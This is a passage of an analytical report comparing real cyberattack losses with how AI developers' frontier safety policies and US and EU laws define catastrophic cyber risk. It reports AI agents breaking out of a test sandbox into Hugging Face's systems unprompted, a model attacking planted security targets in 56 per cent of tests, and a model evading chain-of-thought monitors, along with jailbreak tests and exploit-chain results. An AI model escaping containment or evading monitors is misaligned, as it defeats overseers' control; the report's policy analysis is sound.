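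The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, on or about 29 October 2026, is the second-largest of these losses, after NotPetya. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, put it at more than $6.3 billion and described how the thieves made thousands of apparently automated transactions to hide where the money came from. Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reported that Binance was investigating an engineer's compromised laptop.

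A theft differs from the other losses because the money still exists. The New Indian Express' *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion* (2026) reported that Binance was using company funds to cover its customers' losses. The theft therefore did not become a banking crisis. The larger danger may be that North Korea spends the money on weapons. Radcliffe notes that American agencies regard stolen cryptocurrency as a major source of funds for the country's weapons programmes.

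### Deaths in hospitals

In June 2024, a ransomware gang called Qilin disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. The two worst-affected hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Laboratories could not match donated blood to individual patients, so doctors had to use type O, which most people can safely receive. Restoring nearly all services took months. Synnovis put its own costs at £32.7 million.

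A year later, King's College Hospital trust confirmed the first death linked to the attack (Digital Health, *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*, 2025). The trust said a long wait for a blood test was one of several contributing factors (Infosecurity Magazine, *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*), but its statement does not establish whether the patient would otherwise have lived.

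German prosecutors faced the same problem in 2020. Ransomware had closed the emergency department of a hospital in Düsseldorf, so an ambulance took a critically ill woman to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died, and prosecutors investigated the death as a negligent homicide, but they dropped the case because they could not show that the delay had killed her. Many hospital patients are already close to death, so doctors can rarely say that a cyberattack caused a particular death.

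Researchers try to get around this by comparing groups of patients. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that ransomware hit 163 of 4,531 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota studied older patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who were already in hospital when an attack began. This made the comparison fairer, because hospitals under attack send ambulances elsewhere, which changes the mix of new patients. About 3 in 100 such inpatients normally die in hospital, but about 4 in 100 died during an attack. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

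A cyberattack on one hospital can also harm patients at neighbouring hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of the research, cites a study by Pham and colleagues of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near one that hackers disabled, the share who survived without serious brain damage fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The study covered only a few dozen patients in San Diego, so one or two more survivors would have changed the result a lot.

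The evidence on whether WannaCry caused deaths is mixed. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, although most hospital deaths happen in other departments. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that English hospitals affected by the attack had a higher mortality index for 2017, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected. The disruption lasted about a week, which seems too short to explain a difference over a year. Hospitals with neglected computers may also have had other problems that raised the index.

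Based on the Minnesota study, the best of this evidence, ransomware has probably killed dozens of people in the United States. The estimate leaves out younger patients, people who died at neighbouring hospitals and those who put off treatment, so the true number could be several times larger. Even then, the total would be in the hundreds, spread over many separate attacks and several years.

### Ukraine since 2022

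About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. The modems used a network owned by Viasat, an American company whose customers included the Ukrainian army. The hackers got into the network through a misconfigured remote-access system and sent the modems a program that erased their memory. Operators in Germany could no longer remotely monitor 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks.

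The military effect is unclear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said the army had relied mainly on land lines and kept satellites as a backup. The attack succeeded technically, but the Ukrainians could apparently still communicate by land line.

In December 2023 Russian hackers erased thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, leaving about 24 million customers without service, some for days. A month later, according to the security company Dragos, malware cut off the heating in about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv for two days in freezing weather. Both attacks could have endangered lives, but the Lviv attack affected only part of one city.

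Small Wars Journal (2026) compared the wars between Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Hamas, and Israel and Iran, and found that cyber operations had no meaningful effect on the battlefield, even though some of the world's most capable hackers took part. Atlantic Council's *What the Israel-Iran conflict revealed about wartime cyber operations* (2025) similarly concluded that attacks on financial institutions and other targets had little impact in the June 2025 war.

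### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel got more out of hacking than Iran did. When they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American officials said, Cyber Command disrupted Iranian communications and sensors. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, recounts press reports that Israel used hacked traffic cameras and mobile phone networks to confirm that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was at the compound where the opening strike killed him. Another operation reportedly disrupted phones nearby so that his guards would not receive a warning. (The security firm behind SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* cautions that nobody has published technical evidence about the cameras.)

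If the reports are right, hacking contributed directly to killing a head of state, a larger military effect than anything Russian hackers have achieved in Ukraine, but it did so by helping people aim bombs. The operation drew on years of Israeli preparation, and Uren points out that the advantage faded quickly. The cameras became less useful once targets fled to bunkers, and Iran shut down most of its internet about four hours into the attack.

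Iran's most prominent early response came on 11 March, when hackers wiped computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Stryker confirmed that the attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping around the world. Handala, a group that the American government links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility. Stryker has not confirmed the group's figures for erased devices and stolen data, and SentinelOne found that such claims often go beyond the evidence.

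The closest event to what the old warnings described came in July, when hackers attacked water systems across the United States. They found industrial controllers connected directly to the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords so that staff could no longer see or control the equipment. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA reported that some places had to tell residents to boil their water.

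Estimates of the number of targets vary. In its 30 July alert, the FBI mentioned at least seven states. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that CISA later counted more than 100 exposed systems that hackers had targeted that month. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a count, based on public reports, of 55 attacks in nine states, including 36 in Minnesota. In Georgia, hackers locked out the operators and shut down a pumping station. The count rates that attack as medium in severity and all the others as lower.

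Most places coped well. In Braham, Minnesota, staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Nobody lost water, because the town's water tower usually holds a two-day supply. In Plymouth, a larger city, workers disconnected the controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran everything by hand.

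These attacks weaken one argument against the warnings, that code written to interfere with equipment at one plant cannot easily be reused at another. The hackers used the same simple method on dozens of utilities. The FBI and EPA noticed that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a hacker who got into one could get into others. But locking operators out is much less harmful than poisoning a reservoir or wrecking a pump, which would still require knowledge of each plant.

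The American government has not officially named the attacker. CyberAv3ngers, a group with links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed responsibility. In *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Nikita Shah says she thinks Iran is the likely culprit but doubts that its leaders ordered the attacks. She sees them as opportunistic and meant more to frighten Americans than to hurt them, and she credits manual controls and backup supplies with preventing serious harm.

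Lawson's judgement that cyberattacks have been Iran's least effective response therefore has support from people who study the subject. Shah's earlier CSIS assessment, *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, called Iranian hacking unlikely to change the course of the war. She identifies Iran's hold over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz as its main source of leverage, and few cyberattacks would look effective compared with that.

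Aybars Tuncdogan of King's College London, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that Iran's hackers achieved so little because Iran hadn't built up enough access beforehand. A country that starts breaking into networks only after the bombing begins faces an enemy who is looking for intruders. Tuncdogan accepts that Iran had reasons to hold back against the United States, because an attack that killed Americans could have increased public support for an unpopular war. But Iran was already firing missiles at Israel, so fear of escalation can't explain why its hackers did so little there. Shah adds that air strikes and the internet blackout probably damaged Iran's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

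This explanation is much less reassuring about China, because Volt Typhoon has spent years inside American networks. The Israeli example suggests that a cyberattack would have its greatest effect in the first hours, alongside a conventional attack.

### The cases compared

| Case | Attacker | Way in | Main effect | Deaths | Cost, and who estimated it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | United States and Israel | Probably USB sticks or contractors | About 1,000 broken centrifuges | None reported | No reliable estimate | Months |
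| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Russian military intelligence | Email attachment | 225,000 customers without power | None reported | No public estimate | 6 hours for power, months for remote control |
| Kyiv grid, 2016 | Russian military intelligence | Grid operator's network | A fifth of the city's electricity lost | None reported | No public estimate | 75 minutes |
| Triton, 2017 | Russian state institute, according to American prosecutors | Company network | Two partial plant shutdowns | None reported | No public estimate | Not public |
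| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea | Flaw in Windows | Over 200,000 computers locked | None proven | For the NHS, £92m (British government) | About a week for hospitals |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | Update to accounting software | Data erased at companies worldwide | None reported | $10bn (White House) | Ten days to rebuild Maersk's network |
| Viasat, 2022 | Russia | Remote-access system | Tens of thousands of dead modems | None reported | No public estimate | Weeks |
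| Change Healthcare, 2024 | BlackCat, a criminal gang | Stolen password | Medical claims and payments stopped | None proven | $3.1bn (UnitedHealth) | Two weeks to nine months |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Qilin, a criminal gang | Not public | Blood tests and operations delayed | One, with other causes | £32.7m (Synnovis) | Months |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None (accident) | Faulty update | 8.5 million computers crashed | None proven | $5.4bn for large American firms (Parametrix) | Hours to about ten days |
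| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Criminals, by their own claim | Not confirmed | No car production | None reported | £1.9bn (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | Five weeks to restart |
| American water systems, 2026 | Iran suspected | Controllers on the open internet | Lost pressure, some flooding | None reported | No public estimate | 90 minutes at one plant, longer elsewhere |
| Binance, 2026 | North Korea, according to the FBI | Engineer's laptop suspected | Cryptocurrency stolen | None reported | $6.3bn (Greig) | Binance covering the loss |

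The attacks that broke or switched off equipment were mostly small and brief, while those that cost billions hit data, payments or office computers. No attack has yet both disabled equipment on a large scale and cost billions. The highest cost estimate for any attack, $10 billion for NotPetya, is a twentieth of $200 billion, roughly the minimum for the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Estimated deaths are also far below the thousands in that definition. The best estimate is that ransomware killed dozens of people in American hospitals over six years.

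### Gaps in the record

Some attacks never become public because governments hide their own operations and companies often have good reasons to keep quiet about a break-in. In June 2026, attacks on shared systems disrupted four Iranian banks, and nobody has established who was responsible. SentinelOne treats such public cases as a minimum because Iran reports so little. Still, secrecy is more likely to hide intrusions and failed attempts than a disaster, since no government could conceal a long blackout or thousands of deaths from the people affected.

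The cost estimates cover different things, so the cases can't be ranked exactly. UnitedHealth counted its own expenses, Parametrix modelled the losses of a few hundred companies, and the estimate for Jaguar Land Rover covers much of a supply chain. Hardly anyone has estimated the cost of delayed operations or what victims later spent on security. Even so, the true cost of the worst known attack would have to be about twenty times the estimate to reach OpenAI's threshold.

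Past losses also don't set an upper limit on future ones. In fields where a few events cause most of the damage, such as earthquakes and epidemics, the next record loss can be several times the last one. Two past cyberattacks could have been much worse if the attackers had been a little more skilled or their targets a little less lucky. Hutchins found a way to stop WannaCry within hours, and the Triton hackers accidentally triggered the safety system they were trying to control.

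Two major cyber powers have never fought a full-scale war, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Ukraine had years of practice against Russian hackers and help from Western companies, and Iran was fighting enemies with far better hackers. Neither war shows what China and the United States would do to each other's power, ports and communications if both had prepared for years.

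## How AI companies and laws define catastrophic cyber risk

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on catastrophic risk, which describe the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, came up with the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these policies.

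Each policy has to link a level of harm to an AI ability that a company can test for in advance. This is difficult for cyber because no attack has come near the harm described in the strictest definitions, so nobody can check which abilities would lead to it.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, addresses "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deliberately set a high bar and covers smaller harms in its other safety work. The definition doesn't require a single incident or set a time limit, so a thousand ransomware attacks costing $300 million each would seem to qualify.

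OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A kind of ability has to create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI partly adapted from Meta:

1. Plausible. OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable. OpenAI can test for abilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm.
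3. Severe. The harm would reach the level in the definition.
4. Net new. Nobody could cause the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI doesn't go through the criteria for cyber one by one. A week-long blackout would meet the fifth, "instantaneous or irremediable", because people would feel it at once. It would count even if victims could repair the damage, as Gartzke and other sceptics stress they can. The fourth, "net new", is harder to meet. The specialists at the Naval War College exercise in 2002 thought a state with enough money and time could already cripple American infrastructure, so AI would have to make attacks cheaper, larger or possible for less capable attackers.

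OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of ability. A model reaches the High threshold for cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (those with sensible protections), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real attacks.

OpenAI associates High mainly with an increase in the kinds of harm that cyberattacks already cause. It fears that a model could upset the offence-defence balance by "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". To reach severe harm, the extra attacks would have to cost about twenty times as much as NotPetya. This could happen if AI let thousands of gangs extort companies they now have no time to attack, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many more attacks it expects.

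At this level, OpenAI also worries that a model acting on its own could get around the company's technical controls, because OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

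Before OpenAI releases a High model, it has to protect the model against theft and have safeguards that stop people from misusing it. It also needs safeguards against the model's misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can find zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI says such abilities could lead to "catastrophe from unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". A unilateral actor is a person or group acting alone, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means a state, a gang or a lone extremist. Its High threshold for biological weapons is more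 specific about who the model would help, namely novices.

A model could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold without being able to cause the catastrophe that OpenAI associates with it. Exploits for many systems are enough to reach the threshold, whereas OpenAI describes the danger as exploits for "all software". An attacker who uses an exploit to get into an industrial system must also learn how to operate or break the equipment connected to it, which was the slowest part of Sandworm's preparations in Ukraine. A model as capable as OpenAI describes might well work that out too, particularly if it met the second condition, but it could reach Critical without doing so.

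OpenAI has to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It set out a standard for High models in an appendix but left the Critical standard for later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique published soon after the framework came out, called the High threshold for cyber vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also argued that misuse is a relatively small worry for a model that people can use only through its maker's servers, because the company would probably notice small attacks and could withdraw the model before large ones. This is a good argument about the volume of ordinary attacks, but it is weaker for a single attacker who prepares quietly and strikes once.

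### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI may have reached its "extremely high" threshold less than 17 months after it updated the framework. It released its first model at the High level in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion.

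OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened the encryption that protects the model from theft, and paused any work that did not yet meet the new rules. It also set up automatic monitors to read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and to interrupt dangerous activity.

OpenAI had already slowed its training for a different reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and covered the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. On 18 August, the largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring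 increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20 per cent.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out that the model met the threshold.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept to its own rule, because it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls instead of fully halting development. OpenAI could answer that the rule requires a halt only until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it began doing on the first day. But a rule that lets a company keep working while it specifies the safeguards is much weaker than "halt" suggests. OpenAI could also point out that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, but it has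 at times treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. The August and September announcements list many measures but don't set out a general Critical standard that outsiders could apply to the next model.

OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs monitor for misuse that the model fails to refuse.

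OpenAI also planted tempting targets around some very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its job. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the release, cautions that a lack of failures in tests doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

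OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relies on those monitors to catch a model that misbehaves, so this makes one of its main safeguards less dependable, although Astra mostly evaded them when instructed to.

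OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since the summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dates to 2023, and models were now reaching thresholds that its writers had only imagined. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write a structured argument about risk before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice. In November it published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it doesn't appear to have released a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. If it hasn't, the April 2025 version still applies.

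### What the tests measured

OpenAI's evidence for its decision is mostly about exploits. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Astra might have seen some of those vulnerabilities during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text while doing so. It also found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known about.

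Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Modern browsers run web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits, one to run code inside the sandbox and another to escape it. Astra built a complete chain, so opening a file in the browser was enough to let it run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user's account full control.

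This is strong evidence on the first condition for Critical. Few human specialists can build a full browser exploit chain, and billions of people use browsers and operating systems of this kind. Whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is less clear, and OpenAI doesn't define a critical system. A browser on an office computer is critical only in the sense that so many organisations depend on the same one.

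Irregular, an outside company, tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and came to a more cautious conclusion. Its paper, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used database program that let it run commands on the server.

| Test by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
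|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges on real systems | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with many stages, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular also found a flaw in a browser's engine with Astra's help, but with the browser's sandbox switched off. Irregular's judgement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion, because both conditions for Critical involve hardened targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have drawn out more of the model's abilities than Irregular's tests did. Astra may also be able to defeat some well-protected products but not the best-protected ones, which would fit both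 sets of results.

Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, which matters for the harm OpenAI has in mind. An attacker who wants to black out a region has to stay hidden for months, as Sandworm did. One who only wants to break into as many companies as possible before they install a fix has less need to hide.

Neither OpenAI nor Irregular describes a test in which Astra had to damage physical equipment such as a pump or generator. They also didn't estimate how many people an attack with Astra could kill or how much it could cost. The classification therefore establishes that the model has an ability OpenAI considers dangerous, but the conclusion that this ability could lead to severe harm depends on OpenAI's judgement. Some judgement is unavoidable, since nobody can test a model by having it cause a real disaster. But OpenAI's criteria call for tests that closely track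 the potential for severe harm, and it hasn't published evidence that skill at writing exploits tracks potential deaths or economic damage.

### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of its kind from any AI company, has never had a formal cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that can do AI research. If a model passed one of these thresholds, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards.

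Anthropic put cyber operations in a separate table of abilities that needed "ongoing assessment". It was concerned about models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. It promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider giving access to the most capable ones in stages.

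Anthropic left out a cyber threshold because it didn't yet know where to put one or which safeguards to require. It also thought one might be unnecessary, partly because defenders could use the same abilities as attackers. By contrast, it saw no clear reason to expect defences against weapons of mass destruction to improve enough to compensate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and removed cyber operations. Williams and Freund, AI policy researchers at GovAI, found no explanation and suggested that Anthropic may now think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes in each version up to 3.3 without mentioning cyber operations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in sensitive positions,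 and for automated research, but still none for cyber operations.

Anthropic now reserves "catastrophic risk" in this policy for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This threshold is higher than OpenAI's. A blackout that cost $300 billion and killed 3,000 people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it would probably not destabilise global systems.

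Elsewhere, Anthropic treats cyber as a catastrophic risk. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for legislation, lists cyber among four kinds of catastrophic risk that governments should address. The company also warned officials that its Mythos model made large attacks more likely. To comply with California law, Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers by their abilities.

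The most likely explanation is that Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for different levels of harm in different documents. It would still help to know why cyber disappeared from the Responsible Scaling Policy in the year when models became much better at hacking. The hacking abilities of a model as capable as Astra would not automatically trigger stronger safeguards under the current policy, although Anthropic could still add them.

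### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. One of its cyber thresholds covered models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. Another covered fully automated attacks on organisations with weak security.

By version 3.0, from September 2025, the company had replaced both with a single threshold. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold no longer specifies an amateur attacker, so help to a skilled gang or a government would count too. Because it refers to expected harm, it covers both a small increase in the chance of a huge attack and a large increase in the number of moderate ones. Google DeepMind doesn't give a figure for "severe".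 When a model reaches the threshold, the company has to review a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before making the model generally available.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta instead started with outcomes it wanted to prevent and then asked what a model would contribute to them. It listed three for cyber. In the first, AI breaks into the network of a large company that follows best practice, carrying out the whole attack without human help. In the second, AI finds and reliably exploits zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. The third is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

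None of Meta's three outcomes involves a power station or a water supply, and one of them, scams, doesn't require hacking. Meta classifies a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to bring about one of the outcomes, and then stops developing it. A model is high-risk if it would help significantly but wouldn't be enough by itself, and Meta then doesn't release it. In both cases, the company can go ahead once it has reduced the risk sufficiently.

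The word "uniquely" makes the top level hard to reach, because a model can't uniquely enable something that people could also do with a competitor's model. This is a reasonable way to judge what one model adds, but if every company used it, several equally dangerous models could appear at about the same time and none would be rated critical.

### What the laws cover

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, came closest to the old warnings. It defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition applied whether a model conducted the attacks itself or provided "precise instructions for conducting" them. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid critical harm and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing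 that it focused on the largest models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which the model gives someone expert-level assistance with biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

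As a result, the California definition leaves out much of what people fear. If hackers from Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group inside American networks, used a model as an assistant and approved each step, the cyberattack clause would not seem to apply, however many people died. It probably would apply if they gave the model a target and left it to work overnight. This distinction makes sense if lawmakers were mainly worried about AI that acts by itself, but it means a developer could assess "catastrophic risk" under the law and say little about skilled attackers assisted by a model.

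The figures are much lower than OpenAI's. If a model had released NotPetya on its own, the attack would probably have met California's $1 billion test, although courts might disagree about how much of the damage was to property. A theft as large as the one from Binance in October 2026 would also meet the test if an unsupervised model carried it out, because the law covers theft too. The deaths that researchers attribute to ransomware in American hospitals would not qualify, because they were spread over many separate attacks.

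OpenAI therefore works with two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California and European rules, uses "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. (California's law is slightly broader because it also counts serious injuries.) The document's cyber tiers are almost the same as those in the Preparedness Framework, with Tier 2 matching High and Tier 3 matching Critical, so OpenAI uses much the same abilities as warning signs for two levels of damage that are at least 200 times apart. This suggests that the thresholds don't depend much on the exact amount of harm. The tiers also indicate that the attackers OpenAI has in mind at Tier 2 are "small organizations".

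SB 53 leaves large developers to decide how good at hacking a model must be before they have to act. They must publish their thresholds in a framework and follow it. According to Anthropic, which supported the bill, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing powerful new models, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and pay penalties if they break their commitments. A company could comply by setting a weak threshold and keeping to it, although the public would at least see the threshold.

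New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It covered a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. That would include many kinds of hacking, though the bill didn't mention cyberattacks by name. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely, so SB 53 is probably a better guide than the June text to what developers will have to do in New York.

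The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that adopt it must assess four systemic risks, including cyber offence, which means enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure. A model can do this by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing their impact. The attacker is therefore usually a person or group, and the code treats loss of control over a model as a separate risk.

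The European definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. A regulator could apply it to a wave of ransomware as well as a national blackout, which is useful if the danger is hard to predict, but two companies can reasonably disagree about whether the same model meets it. The code is more exact about reporting. If a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, its developer must report the incident within two days of learning that the model was involved.

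### The definitions side by side

| Policy or law | Ability or conduct | Who attacks | Level of harm | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Any user, or the model itself | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Strong security and safeguards before release |
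| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | "Unilateral actors", or the model itself | Same as for High | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks | Not specified | No figure | Ongoing assessment |
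| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber threshold | Not specified for cyber | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | None specific to cyber |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks | People using the model | "Severe scale", no figure | Safety case before general release |
| Meta, 2025 | Breaks into well-protected companies, exploits zero-days before defenders can fix them, or enables mass scams | People using the model | Catastrophic outcomes, no figure | Withhold release or stop development until Meta has reduced the risk |
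| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Conducts attacks on critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for them | A person or the model | Mass casualties or $500 million | Reasonable care and the ability to shut the model down |
| California SB 53 | Carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | The model | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property, in one incident | Publish and follow a framework, and report incidents |
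| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Commits what would be a serious crime without meaningful human intervention | The model | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| EU Code of Practice | Lowers the barriers to large, sophisticated attacks or increases their impact | Malicious people or groups | No figure | Assess the risk, keep it acceptable and report serious incidents |

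## Which picture of cyber catastrophe the AI thresholds inherited

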